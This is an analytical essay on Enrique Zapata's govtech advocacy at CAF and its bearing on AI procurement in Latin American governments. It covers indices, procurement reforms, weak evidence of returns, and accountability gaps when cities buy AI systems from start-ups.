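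Periódico Zócalo's *Aplaza Sheinbaum a 2027 foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México* (2026) reports that Sheinbaum called regulation indispensable in early December but postponed the forums with experts and legislators until 2027. Those forums could provide the participation that Zapata and Gomez-Mont recommended. Even if they last until the end of 2027, her government will have more than two and a half years left to act on the results, whereas Peña Nieto's had less than nine months left when it announced its strategy.

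## What has Zapata contributed to government AI across Latin America?

At CAF, Zapata has mainly argued for govtech, the idea that governments can modernise by buying from start-ups and other small technology firms. He treats AI as one of the things these firms can supply. He is credited on articles, a guide for governments and a policy brief. Other people, or the bank as an institution, produced CAF's larger reports on AI in government.

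### The argument for buying from small firms

Soon after he joined the bank, Zapata (2019) described govtech as the "micro-outsourcing" of specific stages of public services in *How GovTech can reinvent the state*. For example, a ministry might hire one firm to build an application form and another to check addresses, while its own officials still decided who qualified. Companies would need conditions that let them make a profit, but they would share responsibility for producing public value.

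He developed the argument in *The role of govtech in the achievement of the Sustainable Development Goals* (2023), written with Barbero and Ortiz Galán, two staff members of a partnership on data for sustainable development. They describe how years of austerity had shrunk Latin American governments while their problems became more complex, and how the pandemic then forced them to move services online. They argue that governments could supplement their own staff with "exogenous digital capacities", meaning skills bought from outside firms as needed, and that this spending would also help build a local industry. CAF states in the brief that the ideas are the authors' own, which makes it better evidence of Zapata's views than anything the bank issued as an institution.

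The term "govtech" needed defining because the British government alone was using five definitions. Zapata and colleagues define it as a lasting relationship between public bodies and innovative firms, in any field from irrigation to emergency services. A ministry buying laptops from a small supplier would not meet this definition.

A 2021 CAF study of procurement estimated that governments worldwide would spend about $450 billion on technology that year. The hope was that some of this spending would go to local digital firms and give governments a wider choice of suppliers. The consultancy IDOM wrote the study, which is on the website of Colombia's technology ministry, MinTIC. Zapata signed the prologue with Carlos Santiso, then CAF's director of digital innovation. Santiso and Zapata (2021) made the same case in El País, in *Ibero-America Backs GovTech Startups*.

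Santiso and Zapata also wrote the prologue to *GovTech en Iberoamérica*, a book of essays edited by Ramírez-Alujas, Jolías and Cepeda (2021). In it they compare three approaches. France brings digital entrepreneurs inside government, English-speaking countries let start-ups develop products that the state later buys, and Israel and China invest large sums of public money in new companies. They leave open which approach Latin America should follow. Zapata had described the choice of a model for governing AI in much the same way a year earlier, in his brief with Gomez-Mont.

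### The GovTech Index and the guide

In June 2020, CAF announced the first Ibero-American GovTech Index, which Oxford Insights developed with the bank. CAF's *Govtech y el futuro del gobierno*, a 2020 report produced with Spain's IE University, lists the index among the studies that Santiso's directorate commissioned. The report names Zapata as one of three people who advised on and reviewed it. It is unclear how much he contributed to the index.

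The index has three pillars: the start-up industry, government policy and procurement. They cover whether a country has firms with something to sell, whether the government has a plan for working with them, and whether its purchasing rules let it do so. A country with many start-ups can still score badly on procurement if every tender requires years of audited accounts, which a new company can't have.

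Spain came first with 6.6 out of 10, followed by Portugal with 6.2 and Chile with 5.3. Mexico scored 5.2, and CAF (2020) listed it fifth, just behind Brazil. The best Latin American countries were only a little above the middle of the scale. The pillar scores are more useful than the total because a lively start-up market can lift a country's total even when the federal government has lost interest in digital policy, as happened in Mexico after 2018.

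None of the pillars measures whether public services improved. Nor does a high score mean that a government can supervise what it buys.

Zapata wrote *Guía de preparación para estrategias Govtech* (2021) for officials who wanted to draw up a govtech strategy. He presented the pandemic's economic and social damage as a unique opportunity to digitise the public sector, and included AI among the technologies that CAF was promoting. CAF published an English edition, *Govtech readiness assessment guide* (2021), that December. Its title matches the first recommendation in his brief with Gomez-Mont, which was to measure before planning.

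### What governments did

Colombia and Brazil changed their purchasing rules before Zapata's guide came out, so the guide cannot have caused those changes. Colombia's 2020 law directs public bodies to look for purchases involving new technology and sets different paperwork and assessment methods for small companies. Brazil's procurement law of April 2021 created a clear process for bidders and a single web portal. CAF's influence is easier to trace in Bogotá, where the bank supported a new govtech lab.

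Zapata and colleagues write that even under new rules, procurement staff in Brazil had few complete examples to copy and still worried that they would be taken to court over a financial mistake. The country's National School of Public Administration responded by teaching procurement and technology specialists about each other's fields.

Córdoba, in Argentina, went furthest, setting up what Zapata and colleagues call the first public govtech investment fund in Latin America. The city finances it with 1% of its annual industry tax. The fund can buy shares in a start-up or lend through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. It can also give money that the company repays by training officials or providing other services.

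CorLab (2022), the city's innovation lab, reported on interviews with 16 specialists from six countries about the idea of such a programme. All but one were strongly in favour. They also named obstacles: municipalities lacked people who understood innovation, teams often began with a product instead of a problem, and many officials were unconvinced. Roman Yosif, who ran Chile's government innovation lab, warned that defining a problem badly wastes public money just as a bad tender does. CorLab's magazine also included an opinion piece by Zapata and Rafael Ramos on investing in govtech.

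Political change threatened these programmes, as it had Mexico's AI strategy. The state of Jalisco, in western Mexico, works with 125 local authorities on digital platforms and has to persuade new leaders to keep them after elections. Zapata and colleagues recommend writing govtech policy into regulations, with clear responsibilities and a budget, which is roughly what the 2018 strategy lacked.

### How strong is the evidence that it works?

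Zapata and colleagues report returns of $37.20 for every dollar spent in Colombia and 22 to 1 in Scotland, and a 21% rise in tax revenue over the previous year in Jalisco. These figures are too weak to support a general claim. The Colombian figure comes from a CAF case study of one company, Datasketch, and the Scottish one from a single interview. The rise in Jalisco's tax revenue can't be treated as a return on investment without knowing what the system cost and how much revenue would have risen without it.

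The Jalisco figure comes from a CAF case study of Visor Urbano, a platform for business licences and other permits. Zapata and colleagues credit the platform with reducing corruption by 74% and waiting times by 84%. They do not explain how the corruption figure was calculated, and corruption is much harder to measure than waiting times because the people involved hide it.

Visor Urbano is also an odd example of buying from start-ups, because Jalisco invested in developing it with partners such as Bloomberg Philanthropies and offered it to local authorities. If the figures are right, its success is at least partly evidence in favour of governments building their own tools.

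Zapata and colleagues interviewed public authorities running govtech programmes in Córdoba, Brazil, Colombia, Jalisco and Scotland, and used presentations from the first meeting of CAF's Govtech Leaders Alliance in October 2021. They did not interview citizens who had used the services or governments that had tried govtech and given it up. They concede that, for some of the development goals, nobody has yet proved that the products can be repeated, sold and expanded.

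### Who answers for a bought system?

Zapata came closest to the question of responsibility in an article for the Open Government Partnership, which CAF published under his name in September 2020. The Open Government Partnership's *Govtech Startups to Implement Open Government* argues that a few identifiable people design an open government commitment, but many departments then have to implement it, "diluting responsibilities and incentives to provide effort". Zapata (2020), in *GovTech Startups for Open Governments*, proposes using start-ups and impact investors to get the work done.

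Start-ups may supply the skills those departments lack, and investors may supply money. But a supplier is one more party that can blame somebody else, so responsibility could become more diluted.

Suppose a city buys software that a small firm trained on past inspections to rate business licence applications by risk. A woman who wants to open a café waits four months because the software rated her street as high risk. The clerk can see the rating but not the reasons for it, because the firm considers the model a trade secret. Officials can give her the explanation that Mexico's 2018 impact analysis guide recommends only if the city secured access to those reasons when it signed the contract.

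The contract would need to give the city the records of each rating, ownership of its data and the right to bring in an outside auditor. It would also have to cover what happens if the firm closes. Even with these terms, a city official must be able to overrule the software, because the applicant has no contract with the firm.

A supplier's promise of compensation is worth little if the supplier can't pay. Ualabee, an Argentine start-up that works with Córdoba on a transport app, told CorLab that it had reached more than 3 million users in 25 cities and hoped to finish 2021 with sales of $350,000. A company of that size could do useful work for a city but could not pay for a serious failure. MuniDigital, another Argentine firm, poses a different risk. More than 200 municipalities in six countries use its software every day, and a single fault could affect all of them.

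Córdoba's investment fund adds a conflict of interest. If the city owns shares in a start-up that sells to it, officials have a financial reason to renew the contract and to delay publishing bad results. Zapata and colleagues recommend more public and mixed investment without discussing this conflict. Their 14 recommendations to governments, international organisations and companies include encouraging start-ups to lobby for a govtech strategy, but none concerns audits, liability or the public's right to inspect a system.

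Zapata's position is defensible. A ministry's own software can be just as opaque, and a large foreign supplier may be harder to question than a local firm that needs the contract. Smaller contracts also let a city replace one part of a system without replacing the rest.

This works only if the parts fit together. In the book for which Zapata and Santiso wrote the prologue, José Clastornik and Javier Barreiro argue that common technical standards reduce the risk of being tied to one supplier. They describe how Uruguay's digital government agency set such standards, and report that more than 90% of the country's official procedures were available online by October 2020. The agency had to employ people who could write the standards. Outside firms can therefore add to a government's technical staff, but a government with no technical staff will struggle to choose those firms or check their work.

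Others in the field had paid more attention to responsibility. *Thinking about Govtech* (2019), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, recommended accountability across the whole govtech ecosystem. The Open Contracting Partnership's *AI readiness in the public sector* advises public bodies to define a specific purpose before they buy AI, and to assess the risks and effects of each use. A translation tool and a model that selects people for tax audits need very different checks, even if the same start-up sells both.

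### Where AI fits into the argument

Zapata and colleagues argue that govtech prepares governments for AI because new digital services generate data, working with start-ups improves officials' skills, and the projects leave behind technology for storing and analysing information. Córdoba's transport app, for instance, had four times as many users as the public app it replaced, so it gave the city far more information about journeys.

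Zapata knew from his open data work that more data is useful only if the government has the right to use it and the files follow common formats. App data also covers only the app's users, so a city that planned its buses from app data alone could neglect older passengers and people without smartphones.

Errors could do more harm in some of the brief's examples than in others. OS City, in Panama, developed a platform that uses AI to help governments answer citizens' requests for information, and a wrong answer is usually easy to correct. Apollo.AI advises police, firefighters and ambulance crews on the fastest route, the weather and earlier incidents in the area. If past police records exaggerate the danger in a poor neighbourhood, officers may arrive expecting violence. Zapata and colleagues present the product as a way to improve safety and do not mention this possibility.

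### CAF's reports on AI

CAF dealt more directly with these risks in ExperiencIA, its 2021 report on data and AI in the public sector. The bank identified three challenges for governments: adopting an ethical policy on AI, governing data and algorithms, and preparing the workforce. ExperiencIA is an institutional publication, so its conclusions are best attributed to CAF. Zapata's govtech brief contains a good deal of useful advice on preparing the workforce by training officials, but very little on the other two challenges.

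*The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector of Latin America and the Caribbean*, a 2022 OECD–CAF review, cites the 2020 brief on Mexico that Enrique Zapata wrote with Gomez-Mont. That citation is his documented connection with the review. Jamie Berryhill and Ricardo Zapata, a different person, drafted it, and the acknowledgements do not name Enrique Zapata. The review drew on surveys of governments, interviews and missions to individual countries, a much wider base than the five authorities interviewed for the govtech brief.

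The two institutions' next joint study, *Revisión del Gobierno Digital en América Latina y el Caribe* (2023), has a chapter on public sector innovation with a particular focus on govtech. The OECD credits the opening chapter to Ricardo Zapata, who shares Enrique Zapata's surname.

Enrique Zapata's ideas may have reached the study through his colleagues, though he was not an author. Santiso had moved from CAF to the OECD, where he directed the division that produced the study. María Isabel Mejía, who supervised CAF's side of the work, had commented on Zapata's govtech brief.

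### The region in 2025 and 2026

Govtech has spread beyond CAF. *¿Cómo hacer innovación abierta con enfoque GovTech en tu ciudad?* (Aucique, Salazar and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from ten Latin American and Caribbean cities that used a method developed by IDB Lab, the innovation arm of the Inter-American Development Bank. The field is still small enough that many of the people who assess govtech also promote it. Idoia Ortiz de Artiñano, a co-author of the 2025 publication, had also written a chapter for the 2021 book and advised on Córdoba's programme.

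Progress on AI still varies widely across the region. Chile, Brazil and Uruguay led the Latin American AI Index in 2025. Uruguay's ranking fits the view that a capable central agency helps, although the index covers research, skills and infrastructure as well as government.

CAF now has much more money to influence what governments buy. In September 2026 it pledged over $12 billion for projects with a digital component. The total is a poor measure of spending on AI, since a road or water project could qualify with a modest amount of software. But as a lender, CAF could require borrowers to take steps that a guide can only recommend, such as assessing the risks of any AI system they buy with its money, keeping the right to audit it and naming the official responsible for its decisions.
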